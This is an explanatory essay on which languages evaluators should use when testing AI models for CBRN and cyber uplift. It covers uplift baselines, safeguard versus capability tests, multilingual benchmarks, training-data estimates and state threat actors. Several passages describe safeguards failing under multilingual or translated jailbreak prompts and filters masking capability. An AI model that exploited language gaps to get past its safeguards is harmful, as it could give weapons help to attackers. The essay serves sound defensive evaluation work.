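# Choosing which languages to test for dangerous AI capabilities

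## What dangerous-capability tests measure and why language matters

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could materially help someone cause large-scale harm, above all with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or through serious cyberattacks. Developers run these tests on their own models, usually before release, and government AI safety institutes run them too. Several developers have published rules naming the capabilities they would consider intolerable without extra protection, and they use the tests to find out whether a new model has any of them. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) argued that biological evaluations should look first for capabilities that could lead to something like a pandemic, and should do so before the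 model is released, while there is still time to act.

Almost all of these tests are in English, although the models answer in many other languages. Evaluators cannot test every language in depth, so they have to pick. The most direct published guidance on how to pick is the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a short brief from a non-profit that six large AI developers fund.

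### What the tests look like

The cheapest kind of test is a list of questions. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) used a set of 108 questions called ProtocolQA. Each question shows a published laboratory procedure, altered to include one error that ruins the experiment, and asks which correction would fix it. Nova Premier, then Amazon's most capable model, scored 48%, against 34% for its predecessor. The procedures are ordinary biology, used as a proxy because a weapon-maker would also need to work out why an experiment has failed.

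Other tests give the model a longer task and leave it to work through the steps with software tools. In cybersecurity, these are usually capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver has to break into a practice program and read out a hidden string. In an easy one that Krishna and colleagues describe, Nova Premier inspected a file, recognised that it was compressed, unpacked it, ran it and found the string. In a harder one, which involved rebuilding a damaged encryption key, the model made a sound plan but never finished carrying it out, a failure that a quiz would not have revealed.

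The most expensive tests are human uplift studies, in which researchers give two groups of people the same tasks and the same resources, except that only one group gets the model, and then compare the results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran one for eight weeks in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave 76 the internet and 77 the internet plus the leading models of three developers. The tasks, a harmless stand-in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, were growing cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus that carries a fluorescent protein. Four people in the model group and five in the internet-only group completed the core sequence. The model group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though a gap of that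 size could be chance (P = 0.059).

So few people finished that the trial had little power to detect a difference, and the models it used are now more than a year old. It is a better guide to method than to what current models can do. The trial also recruited only people with enough English to follow written technical protocols. It measured how much the models helped English-speaking novices in Boston, and the result might differ for novices in Tehran or São Paulo.

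### Uplift, and what the person has already

These trials try to measure uplift, which Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. The baseline is what that person could do without the model, using web search, books and colleagues, so a model that only repeats the contents of a textbook gives no uplift to someone who already has the book.

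Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, turned the idea into a rule with numbers. Novices wrote attack plans with or without a model's help, and experts who did not know which was which scored them. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and came to at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and it had to appear both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an existing plan. The results show how much work the baseline does. In all four CBRN domains the experts judged a fair share of the model's instruction to be at expert level, from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. Yet only in the radiological domain did the model give material uplift over a search engine. (Amazon then added protections, and in a repeat test the model no longer crossed the thresholds.)

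Both sides of the comparison can change with the language. A model may well be worse at chemistry in Burmese than in English, but the Burmese-language web may have so little chemistry that a mediocre answer in Burmese would add more to what a person could already find than a better answer would in English. But anyone who reads some English or has a translation program can also use the English-language web, which raises the baseline. These effects are hypothetical, and to test them evaluators would need to know what people can find in each language without the model. The Frontier Model Forum lists building such baselines as work still to do.

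The right language for a test also depends on who the attacker is. A threat model is a stated account of who might cause harm, by what route and with what help from the model. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Forum describes developers working with specialists to turn a broad danger into detailed scenarios, then designing tests to fit them. In three of Gupta and colleagues' four domains, the attacker is a lone individual with $7,500 who wants to cause at least a hundred casualties. The people who played him needed at least one college-level course in a relevant science, and Advanced Placement classes, which American high schools teach, counted. An attacker like that very probably works in English. If the attacker is instead a technician in another country's weapons programme, English may be the wrong language to test in, even though the chemistry is the same.

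### What a model can do, and whether its safeguards hold

Safeguards are meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. They include the refusals that developers train into the model and separate filters that screen what users type and what the model produces. A capability test aims to measure the most a model could do without safeguards, while a safeguard evaluation tests whether they work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* makes the same distinction and adds that evaluators may retrain the model or give it extra tools when testing capability, but mainly try out prompts when testing safeguards.

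One test of Nova Premier produced findings about both capability and safeguards from the same questions. Krishna and colleagues report that outside specialists gave the model 120 biology prompts with its refusals in place. As a measure of capability, the specialists rated the accuracy of its direct answers at 8.7 out of 10. The safeguards failed on 44 prompts, which the model answered even though the specialists had marked them as ones it should definitely not answer. If the 120 prompts were translated into Amharic, accuracy might fall while the model answered more prompts it should have refused, and a single score combining the two could stay the same.

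Safeguards can also hide what a model is capable of. In one of the capture-the-flag puzzles, a content filter cut Nova Premier off before it wrote the final step, so the failure doesn't show whether the model could have written it. METR, an independent evaluation group that reviewed Amazon's separate tests of AI research, recommended repeating some of them with the filters off. Any test in a new language would have the same problem, because a poor answer may reflect either a lack of knowledge or a refusal. Some developers therefore keep what the Frontier Model Forum calls "low-refusal models", copies with fewer safety restrictions that they use only for testing. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open model with close ties to Switzerland, describes a similar arrangement across five languages. For misuse such as CBRN, evaluators test both the model meant for release and a version without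 its trained refusals.

The two kinds of test call for different lists of languages. A capability test in Tamil adds little if the model is at its best in English and the attacker reads English, unless the model can produce something in Tamil that it does not produce in English. For capability tests, the languages worth testing are those that the model handles well enough to matter and that an attacker in the threat model would plausibly use.

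The attacker's own language matters little when testing safeguards. Someone who speaks no Zulu can use a translation program to submit a request in Zulu and translate the answer back, and needs to find only one language in which the safeguards fail. For this reason, the Frontier Model Forum recommends testing more languages for jailbreaks (prompts built to get past safeguards) than for capability. Testing many languages is also more practical for jailbreaks, because checking whether a model refuses takes less expertise than checking whether its chemistry is right. But a failed safeguard does not by itself mean the attacker gets dangerous help, since the model's chemistry may be poor in that language.

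### Seven thousand languages

Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the more than 7,000 languages people speak, according to the Frontier Model Forum. They mostly cover harms such as toxicity and hate speech. Public tests for CBRN and advanced cyberattacks rely even more heavily on English.

One exception is *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), an English and Korean benchmark that Scale AI, a data company, built with South Korea's AI safety institute. Of its 1,235 tasks, 389 concern CBRN weapons or explosives. But it is closer to a safeguard evaluation than to a capability test, because it measures how much harmful content models produce under adversarial prompts and has no comparison group of people working without the model.

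Researchers usually sort languages by how much digital text is available for training. High-resource languages have a lot and low-resource languages have little, with no agreed cut-off between them. Government institutes chose eight languages besides English to span this range in a joint test of AI agents, reported in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026): Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. French and Mandarin clearly belong at the high end and Kiswahili and Telugu much lower, but others might dispute the classification of Serbian as low-resource in *Apertus 1.5*. The labels don't indicate how many people speak a language; Telugu, for example, has tens of millions of speakers.

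Translating the existing English tests into more languages would not close the gap, because someone must also check the translations and judge the answers. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, four to six specialists graded each attack plan in English, and the researchers acknowledge that relying on experts makes the method costly and hard to scale. Graders working in another language would need to know both the science and the language, and few people do.

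### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

The Forum was founded in 2023. Its *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to *Our mission*, it is funded by member fees and focuses mainly on CBRN and advanced cyber threats. It also helped fund the Cambridge laboratory trial. The multilingual brief, dated July 7, 2026, is the only one of the eighteen issue briefs on its *Publications* page that is about languages.

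The Frontier Model Forum gives three reasons to test models in languages other than English. First, people who might misuse a model do not all work in English. Second, a model that behaves safely in English may behave differently in other languages. Third, some technical knowledge is found mainly in non-English sources, so an English-only test may understate what the model can provide. The Forum cites experiments for the second reason but none for the third, which bears most directly on capability. It also says researchers do not yet know whether safety weakens in other languages because of the model itself, the filters around it, or both. It therefore wants evaluators to test the model and the finished product separately.

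The brief offers criteria for choosing languages and a system of tiers, but it does not weight the criteria or assign any languages to the tiers. It reports no new experiments. It was written by a trade body and summarises what the body's members, who make the models under test, are starting to do. That is a reason to treat it with some care, though it recommends more testing by the body's own funders, which does not seem self-serving.

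### Misuse by people

Developers also test whether a model could carry out AI research on its own, but language matters much less there than in tests of whether people could misuse a model. Krishna and colleagues describe one task in which the model must make a training program run faster without changing its results. It reads scripts, edits them, runs them and reads the error messages. No user converses with the model or is meant to learn from it, so translating the instructions into Hindi would reveal something about the model's Hindi but very little about the danger. The Forum's multilingual brief covers only CBRN and cyber. Cyber is arguably a mixed case, since code is the same everywhere but the person asking for help with it still has to ask in some language.

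A language's priority for testing depends on what the model can do in that language, who might misuse it there, how many people use it, how well its safeguards work, and what a test would cost.

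## Training data and what a model can do in each language

There is a good argument for testing dangerous capabilities only in English. Leading models usually perform best in English, most likely because developers have far more English training text. If that holds for chemistry and biology too, the English score is a ceiling on the help anyone can get in any language. A Turkish speaker can use a translation program to put the question to the model in English and translate the reply. A separate test in Turkish would then take up scarce experts' time and produce a lower score.

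An English test shows the most help a model can give only if the model is at its best in English. Whether a Turkish speaker can get that much help depends on how well translation works. If translation is bad, the English test overstates the danger from some people, which is a tolerable error in a safety test. It would be a more serious error to understate the danger, which would happen if the model gave better help in Turkish than in English.

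### How far ahead English is

In *MAPS*, Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) measured the gap for AI agents, which are models that work through a task with tools such as a web browser. They translated the instructions in existing English benchmarks into German, Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese, Italian, Russian, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Arabic, Hebrew and Hindi, but left the websites, code and correct answers unchanged. On GAIA, a set of 165 research questions that require browsing and reading documents, the agent got 47.4% right in English and an average of 35.8% in the other eleven languages. The gap was only 0.1 points on 140 hard mathematics problems and 1.3 points on 100 programming tasks.

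The difference seems to come from how much of a task is prose. A mathematics problem is largely notation, which the translators left alone, while a GAIA question is nearly all ordinary language. The agent that lost 12 points on GAIA lost almost nothing on the mathematics problems, so the agent itself did not cause the drop. This pattern is plausible, though it covers only a handful of benchmarks, and it matters for deciding which dangers to test in which languages. Much of the work in a cyberattack is code, so the English score is probably a fair guide to what an attacker can get in any of these languages. Phishing is an exception, since the message has to be convincing in the victim's language. Help with a biological protocol is mostly prose, so the language of the request is more likely to matter.

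Hofman and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could get better results by machine-translating questions into English. When they did this with the non-English GAIA questions, the agent's score rose from 35.8% to 42%, closing a little over half of the gap with English. Translation errors are a simpler explanation for the remaining gap than the one the researchers give, which is that agents have deeper limits in reasoning across languages. An agent that receives its question in English is no longer working across languages, but these questions had been translated from English into, say, Hebrew and back again. Native speakers who checked a quarter of the benchmark found that 5.8% of the translations could no longer be answered with confidence. An attacker who writes in Hebrew would need to translate the question only once, so 42% may be too low an estimate for them. However, GAIA answers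 are short, so the test didn't measure any errors from translating a long technical reply back into Hebrew, which an attacker might need to do.

The evidence mostly supports the English-only argument, though its age is a reason for some caution. The GAIA agent ran on o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. Scores rose with the newer GPT-5-mini, but the gap was still 10 points. GPT-5-mini is a small model from 2025, so the gap may be narrower for today's strongest models.

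The argument is strongest when the English result is bad enough to determine the model's rating on its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the report published with these two versions of one model, rates the model as able to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic has therefore put biological safeguards on the public version. Finding that the model can give the same help in Korean would not change that rating, but it would be a reason to check that the safeguards work in Korean.

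Anthropic judges, with some uncertainty, that Claude Opus 5 falls short of the company's next threshold, which a model crosses if it can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. That judgement might change if the model did even slightly better in another language. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes the attacker at this level as a well-resourced team. Such a team can presumably hire translators, so it would benefit from testing the model in several languages and using the best one.

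### Where another language might do better

One of the Frontier Model Forum's reasons for multilingual testing is that some knowledge is recorded mainly in languages other than English. Such knowledge could let a model exceed the English ceiling, but only if the training data contains it in, say, Russian and not in English, and the model produces it when asked in Russian but not when asked in English. The second condition is doubtful because models can use in one language what they learned in another, which is called cross-lingual transfer. If transfer worked perfectly, a question in English would elicit the Russian knowledge just as well, and the English ceiling would hold.

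Transfer between languages is imperfect. Hofman and colleagues cite earlier research on a "cross-lingual knowledge barrier" that affects models as large as GPT-4. In their own experiment, they took tasks that an agent had solved in English but failed in every other language, and compared the agent's opening plan in each language with the English instruction. The English plan matched the instruction best in 85.7% of cases on GAIA, compared with 25% for a programming agent. This suggests that agents sometimes misread the task at the start and never recover. But the researchers selected only tasks that the agent had solved in English alone, and they compared every plan with an English text, so the design of the comparison accounts for some of the English advantage.

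A failure to understand Hindi instructions is the opposite of what the knowledge exception requires. To look for that exception, an evaluator needs questions whose answers appear only in non-English sources, and should ask the model each one in both the source language and English. *MAPS* could hardly find such a case, because its questions were all originally in English and its web pages and documents stayed in English. Harmless questions would be enough for a first test, such as details of an industrial process from a Japanese trade manual or a point in a Russian engineering standard. If models answered these equally well in English, the case for testing weapons knowledge in Japanese or Russian would be much weaker. If they did better in the source language, evaluators would have a reason to build the more expensive test of weapons knowledge.

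The test should cover models with web search as well as models working from memory. An agent asked in English may search only in English and miss a document that it would have found and read easily if asked in Japanese. An attacker would then get different help depending on the language of the question, because of how the agent searched rather than what the model knew.

Local knowledge may matter more than laboratory technique. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an answer that looks low-risk elsewhere may give an attacker real help in a country with weak controls on access to biological materials. Facts about a country's suppliers and regulations are more likely than the principles of chemistry to exist only in that country's language. An English-speaking chemist grading the answer might also miss the significance of those facts.

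English performance may also not be a ceiling if the developer did not train the model mainly on English. A Chinese developer may have used so much Chinese text that its model is better in Chinese than in English, at least on some subjects. The studies discussed here contain little evidence either way. Hofman and colleagues tested one Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen-2, but they measured only how often attacks on an agent succeeded, and they reported an average over eleven languages, which could hide an unusual result in Chinese.

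Evaluators can easily handle this exception by running a harmless science test in Chinese and English and comparing the scores before choosing a language for the dangerous questions. If the scores are close, it would be prudent to run the dangerous-capability test in both languages and use the higher result as the ceiling. The English-only argument still holds, except that the test should be in whichever language the model is best in.

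### People who cannot follow the answer

Someone who reads no English has to trust the translation of whatever the model writes. A mistranslated temperature or a dropped "not" can ruin a procedure, and the reader can't easily spot the error. Longer answers carry a greater risk of such errors. Native speakers found an error rate of 5.8% in *MAPS*. That figure was not meant for this purpose, but if each step of a twenty-step procedure had a 5.8% chance of being unusable, and the errors were independent, the chance that all twenty steps were usable would be 0.942^20, or about 30%.

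That calculation is too pessimistic as a forecast, because translation has probably improved since 2025, a reader can ask about a step that makes no sense, and the model can usually answer in the reader's language without translation. But it does show why a short-answer test is weak evidence of how well someone could follow a long protocol.

The English score is still an upper limit on the help a model can give, because people who struggle with English output get less help than that score suggests. An evaluator who wants only the worst case can ignore these people, but one who wants to know how many people a model makes dangerous also needs to know how well it explains things in their language.

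People know English to different degrees, and how well they can use it may depend on the task. A chemist in Delhi may think in Hindi and write the technical terms in English, and someone with school English may understand a list of materials but not an explanation. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing combinations of language, cultural context and fluency or expertise for this reason. A useful capability test would compare people with the same scientific training but different levels of English, with some using the model in English and others in their own language.

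### More uplift from a weaker model

People who can't follow English output usually can't use the English-language web very well either, which lowers their baseline as well as the value of the model. In a hypothetical example, an English reader scores 40 out of 100 on a harmful task with ordinary resources and 55 with the model, while a reader of another language scores 20 without the model and 45 with it. The model is weaker in the second language and its user gets a lower final score, but the uplift is 25 points, compared with 15 for the English reader. A rule that counted only improvements of 20 points or more would clear the model in English and flag it in the other language.

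The English ceiling limits the second reader's score, but the uplift can still exceed the English figure. To judge whether the larger uplift is also more dangerous, the evaluator has to determine what score indicates enough ability to cause harm.

| Score needed to cause harm | English reader (40 without the model, 55 with it) | Reader of the other language (20 without, 45 with) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Could already do it | Can do it only with the model |
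| 42 | Can do it only with the model | Can do it only with the model |
| 50 | Can do it only with the model | Cannot do it |

If the task needs a score of 30, the model creates new danger only among readers of the second language, and an English test would not detect it. If the task needs 50, all the new danger is among English readers, because the 25-point uplift in the second language still leaves its average reader below 50. Real people vary around these averages, so some readers of the second language would probably still reach 50. Even so, low-baseline languages look most worrying for the easier kinds of harm, where English readers need no help and others do. For the hardest tasks, which the worst scenarios depend on, much of the argument for testing only in English still holds.

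The baseline of 20 also assumes that the second reader can't easily use English sources. With a free translation program, that reader might score 35 without the model. If the score with the model stays at 45, the uplift falls to 10, less than the English reader's. The Frontier Model Forum wants language-specific baselines that consist of web searches and reference works in the target language. Using only those would exaggerate uplift for anyone who uses a translation program. It would be better to measure the baseline with and without translation, since some people will use it well and others hardly at all.

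Measuring the baseline first can also make a trial unnecessary. If the English score is a true ceiling, a person with comparable training should do no better with the model in another language than the English reader did. The uplift in that language can then be at most A − B, where A is the English reader's score with the model and B is the baseline in the other language. In the example, this limit is 55 − 20, or 35 points. The actual uplift was 25, so the limit is loose, but the evaluator can calculate it without testing the model in the second language. If the limit is below the smallest uplift that would count as material, the trial is unnecessary. If it isn't, the evaluator at least knows which languages leave room for a large effect. Measuring the baseline still takes people and money.

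### Published scores by language

The choice of languages to test depends on how good models are at the relevant subjects in each language, but there is little public evidence of this. The Frontier Model Forum cites no CBRN capability score for any individual language in its brief. Evaluators therefore have to estimate this ability from tests of general knowledge.

Anthropic reports Claude Fable 5.1's scores on two multilingual tests. The model averaged 94.0% on Global MMLU, a 42-language version of a widely used multiple-choice exam covering school, university and professional subjects. The languages range from French and German to Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. It averaged 93.0% on MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten languages of India. Anthropic's earlier *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 adds a third test, INCLUDE, which takes its questions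 from regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages. Mythos 5 averaged 90.5% on INCLUDE, compared with 93.2% on Global MMLU.

These high scores would be hard to reach without a lot of cross-lingual transfer. There is surely much less university-level medicine or law written in Igbo than in English, so a model that answers such questions in Igbo has probably learned most of the material from text in other languages. It is therefore probably wrong to assume that a model is useless in low-resource languages.

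But an average over 42 languages is nearly useless for choosing among them. If 39 of the languages in Global MMLU averaged 95.5%, the other three, Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa, could average 74.5% and the overall figure would still be 94.0%. Anthropic says in the same report that "output quality varies by language". It must have a score for each language to calculate the average, and publishing those scores would take little extra work.

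Small score differences between models are even less informative. In June, Anthropic listed Mythos 5 at 93.2% on Global MMLU. In September, it listed Fable 5, which has the same underlying weights, at 93.6%. Each figure comes from a single run. The 0.4-point difference is as large as the reported gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

Global MMLU also has features that could make a model look more even across languages than it is. If a model scores near the maximum, its scores can't differ much between languages. The questions are translations of an old English exam, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that where the English original has leaked into training data, the translated versions may be contaminated too. A model might then pick the right answer in Yoruba because it remembers the question from English. This kind of transfer wouldn't help anyone with a new problem. INCLUDE avoids the translation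 problem by using questions that people wrote in each language. Its lower average score can't be attributed to weaker transfer, though, because its questions and many of its languages differ from those in Global MMLU.

The larger difficulty is that choosing an answer takes much less skill in a language than explaining a procedure in it. A model could plausibly score 90% on multiple-choice chemistry in Telugu and still write Telugu instructions that a technician would find confusing. GAIA has the same limitation, since the agent only has to understand the question and return a short answer. In the CBRN trial by Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, experts graded whole attack plans.

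Hofman and colleagues chose twelve languages from different families and scripts, but most have plenty of digital text. They say future work should add very low-resource languages, such as Amharic and Uyghur. The 11.6-point average gap they found on GAIA should not be assumed to hold for those languages, where it might be much larger.

### Estimating the training data

For a language with no published score, the amount of training text in that language is the next-best guide to what a model can do, but developers seldom disclose it. Anthropic describes the training data for Fable 5.1 as a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists public information from the internet, material from partners, and material that users and human trainers provide or generate. Neither description gives the share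 of training data in any language.

An outsider estimating how much training data a model has in each language can start with Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies a large part of the public web and publishes each language's share of the pages. In recent years, English has made up somewhat under half of the pages, and every other language well under a tenth. Multiplying a language's share by the size of the training set gives an estimate of the amount of data in that language. In a training set of 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), a language that accounts for 0.1% of the web would contribute about 15 billion.

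What developers do to the text after collecting it can change this estimate a lot. If a developer shows the model everything in that language three times to make up for its scarcity, the 15 billion becomes 45 billion. If a quality filter designed around English removes two-thirds of it, only 5 billion is left. An outsider usually can't tell which happened, so the estimate is uncertain by a factor of nine from this alone. Pages also vary in length, and language detection software makes more mistakes with small languages. Anthropic also runs its own web crawler, which may collect a different mix of languages from Common Crawl's, and nobody outside the company knows what languages its private and synthetic data are in.

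A language's share of web pages also doesn't measure which subjects those pages cover. One language can have millions of pages about shopping and sport but very little about chemistry, while another has few web pages but a large technical literature in scanned books. The second language would be more interesting for CBRN tests, but it would rank lower by share of Common Crawl pages.

Most open models are only of limited help to an evaluator. Developers of models such as Alibaba's Qwen let anyone download the finished model but don't release the text they trained it on. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception. The Apertus team trained the first version on 15 trillion tokens of documented text in more than 1,000 languages, and has made all of the training datasets available to download. An evaluator could count the tokens in each language and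 even measure how much of the text is about chemistry.

The count would be accurate for Apertus but unreliable for other models. The Apertus team set out to cover many languages, which might matter less to a commercial developer. The team also excluded material with restrictive licences and pages from websites whose owners had opted out of crawling, including pages that older crawls had already collected. If scientific publishers are more likely than other sites to impose such restrictions, Apertus will have less technical text than its competitors, and the gap may be larger in some languages than in others.

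A model's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens before the model reads it, offers a different kind of evidence. Its makers usually start with single characters or bytes and repeatedly join the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until they have a fixed list of pieces. Common words in a well-represented language end up as single tokens, while words in a rare language stay in fragments. An evaluator can therefore count the tokens in the same passage in several languages. If the English version needs 100 and the Burmese version 250, the sample probably contained little Burmese. This works for many closed models too, since developers tend to charge by the token and report the count. Where the list of joins is public, its order gives further clues about the sample, because the most common pairs come first.

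However, the tokeniser reflects the sample its makers used to build it, which may be quite different from the model's training data. For version 1.5 of Apertus, for example, Xu and colleagues kept the 131,072 text tokens of version 1.0 and added new ones only for images and audio. They then trained the smaller model on about 4 trillion more tokens and the larger one on about 2 trillion. The text part of the tokeniser shows no sign of that extra training. Writing systems also distort the count, because some scripts take more bytes per character and so start out in smaller pieces.

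Together, these methods can sort languages into rough bands (plenty of data, some, very little), but they aren't precise enough to rank Telugu against Kiswahili. Even with an exact count of the training text in a language, an evaluator couldn't reliably infer the model's ability in it, because a model can do well in a language with little text by applying what it learned in others. How well this transfer works probably varies with the subject and with the language's similarity to better-represented ones.

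Testing the model directly on something harmless and close to the subject would be more informative. ProtocolQA, Amazon's quiz on faulty laboratory procedures, is a good candidate. Its questions are multiple choice, so a computer can mark them in any language, and the evaluator needs experts only to check the translation. The task is also hard enough for differences between languages to show. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 70.2% on the company's own test of finding and fixing errors in protocols, well below the 94.0% that Fable 5.1 reached on Global MMLU. A translated protocol test would give evaluators a score for each language in a relevant subject, which they could use to decide where a full capability test is worth running. It wouldn't measure uplift or show whether the model can write a usable protocol in Burmese.

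## The languages of weapons programmes and armed groups

A model's skill in Korean or Arabic adds to the danger only if someone who means harm would use the model in that language. The Frontier Model Forum includes "risk actor presence" and "regional threat activity" among its criteria for choosing languages, but does not explain how to measure either. To measure them, an evaluator could list the plausible attackers, estimate how much each would gain from a model, list the languages each works in, and add up the estimated gains by language. This method is an inference from how developers already build threat models, not an established procedure.

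### From attackers to languages

In the first step, the evaluator gives each attacker a weight that combines how likely the attacker is to try with how much harm a success would do. The second step, estimating the gain, is harder. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, describe a biological attack as a chain of stages that starts with an intention and ends with a release. Knowledge helps with only some of the stages, and the attack fails if any one of them fails. An attacker's gain from a model is therefore the rise in the chance of getting the knowledge right, multiplied by the chance that everything else works. The extra danger from that attacker is

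w × (k₁ − k₀) × r

where w is the attacker's weight, k₀ and k₁ are the chances of getting the knowledge right without and with the model, and r is the chance that everything else works. The evaluator then divides each attacker's extra danger among the languages the attacker works in, and adds up the shares for each language. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Attacker | Weight | Chance of getting the knowledge right, without and with the model | Chance that everything else works | Extra danger | Working languages |
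|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State programme | 1,000 | 95%, 97% | 90% | 18 | Russian 50%, English 50% |
| Armed group with a few trained members | 300 | 30%, 60% | 20% | 18 | Arabic 70%, English 20%, French 10% |
| Lone individuals without training | 2,000 | 10%, 50% | 1% | 8 | English 100% |

English scores 20.6, Arabic 12.6, Russian 9 and French 1.8. The lone individuals learn the most from the model but add the least danger, because they can rarely do the rest of the work. The state programme learns almost nothing, but even a small gain matters because the programme has a high weight and can very probably do everything else. The armed group has some training and equipment but lacks particular knowledge, which is where a model would probably help most.

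The ranking below English is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. If the model raised the state programme's chance of getting the knowledge right to 98% instead of 97%, Russian would score 13.5 and overtake Arabic. Nobody has measured that chance for any real weapons programme, and an outsider probably couldn't measure it to within a percentage point.

Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 posed no immediate biological risk, partly because early trials had found no significant advantage over the internet. That conclusion no longer describes current models, since Anthropic rates its own 2026 model as able to help people who have basic technical training. The point about the chain is less dated. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials for such work, and a better-informed attacker still needs a laboratory.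 However, a model that can help someone work out why an experiment failed would also raise r, so the invented 1% for lone individuals may become too low.

### What governments say about states

For the first step, an evaluator can identify the states from what governments publish about each other. In its annual report on compliance with arms-control agreements, the US State Department (2025) named four countries over biological weapons.

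| State | US judgement | What the state has declared | Main language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Maintains an offensive programme, in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention | "Nothing new to declare" about biodefence research | Russian |
| North Korea | Has a national offensive programme, in violation of the convention | Nothing relevant to report in 1990, and no declaration since | Korean |
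| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to research and develop agents for offensive purposes | No biodefence programme, though some defensive studies | Farsi |
| China | Has done research with possible weapons uses; the US cannot tell whether it eliminated a past programme | Annual declarations since 1989, none of which mentions an offensive programme | Mandarin |

The four judgements differ a good deal in strength, and the weights should differ too. The State Department is definite about Russia and North Korea. It does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep a weapons option open, and its finding on China is mostly about past conduct and about toxin research that might have a peaceful purpose. The findings also cover 2024. Since then, US-led strikes have left Iran's government "largely degraded", as Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told senators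 in the remarks printed in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). (ODNI is her former office, which oversees the US intelligence agencies.)

These are one government's judgements about its rivals, and the rivals do not accept them. According to the encyclopaedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, no state today admits to having or seeking biological weapons, and the treaty has no formal system for checking compliance. President Yeltsin publicly admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run a programme, so the dispute with Russia is over whether it ended. North Korea has answered American concern with accusations of its own. *North Korea warns US-ROK WMD cooperation could trigger nuclear response* (Reddy, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a ministry spokesperson accused the United States and South Korea of trying to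 start a nuclear and chemical conflict.

Outsiders have been able to check some American claims, with mixed results. North Korea's chemical weapons are the best-supported case. La Opinión's *Reporte revela datos sobre las armas químicas de Corea del Norte* (2026) describes a search of open sources by researchers at RUSI, a London defence institute. They found that North Korean factories and universities have the equipment and raw materials for chemical weapons, but said this does not prove production. Margaret Kosal of Georgia Tech told the newspaper's source that the 2017 killing of Kim Jong-un's half-brother with a nerve agent proved that North Korea had produced them.

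The record on China is less clear. China declared a small former chemical weapons programme in 1997, and international inspectors have since carried out more than 500 inspections to verify that it is gone, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. In 2003 the United States alleged that China still had an advanced chemical weapons research programme, but it has softened that allegation in recent years. In February 2026 a US official claimed that China had conducted a secret nuclear test in June 2020, but the head of the international test-ban monitoring body said it had detected no such event, according to Ynetnews' *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026). The official had also said that China used a method to muffle the signal, so the monitors' answer weakens the claim but does not refute it. No equivalent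 body monitors biological weapons, so an evaluator who doubts the American findings about them cannot check them in the same way. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticised an earlier edition of the US compliance report for offering little evidence.

The list of accused states also changes faster than weapons programmes probably do. According to the Arms Control Association, the edition covering 2002 and 2003 named Cuba and Syria, as well as today's four states, over biological weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's comparison of the 2018 and 2019 editions found that Russia was the only country with a biological profile in 2018 and that the others returned the next year. Kimball, in *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*, reports that the 2020 edition listed Myanmar among the countries with nuclear, chemical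 or biological failings. An evaluator who copied each list into a testing plan would have included Spanish for Cuba, tested biology only in Russian in 2018, and added Burmese for Myanmar two years later. A list that combined several editions and gave less weight to states that appear only once would change less.

There is more agreement about who carries out cyberattacks, because victims can examine the intrusions. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) names China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups, with China as the most active and persistent. ODNI does not say what languages the ransomware groups use, but messages leaked in 2022 from Conti, one of the largest, were mostly in Russian.

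### Why a state's language may say little

Most research in chemistry and biology is published in English, whatever the researchers' nationality, and a scientist who could run part of a weapons programme has very likely read English papers since university. Such a scientist can question a model in English and understand the reply. If the English answer is at least as good as the Russian one, an English capability test already covers Russia's weapons scientists. In the invented example, the 9 points for Russian would then move to English, which would score 29.6, and Arabic would be a clear second.

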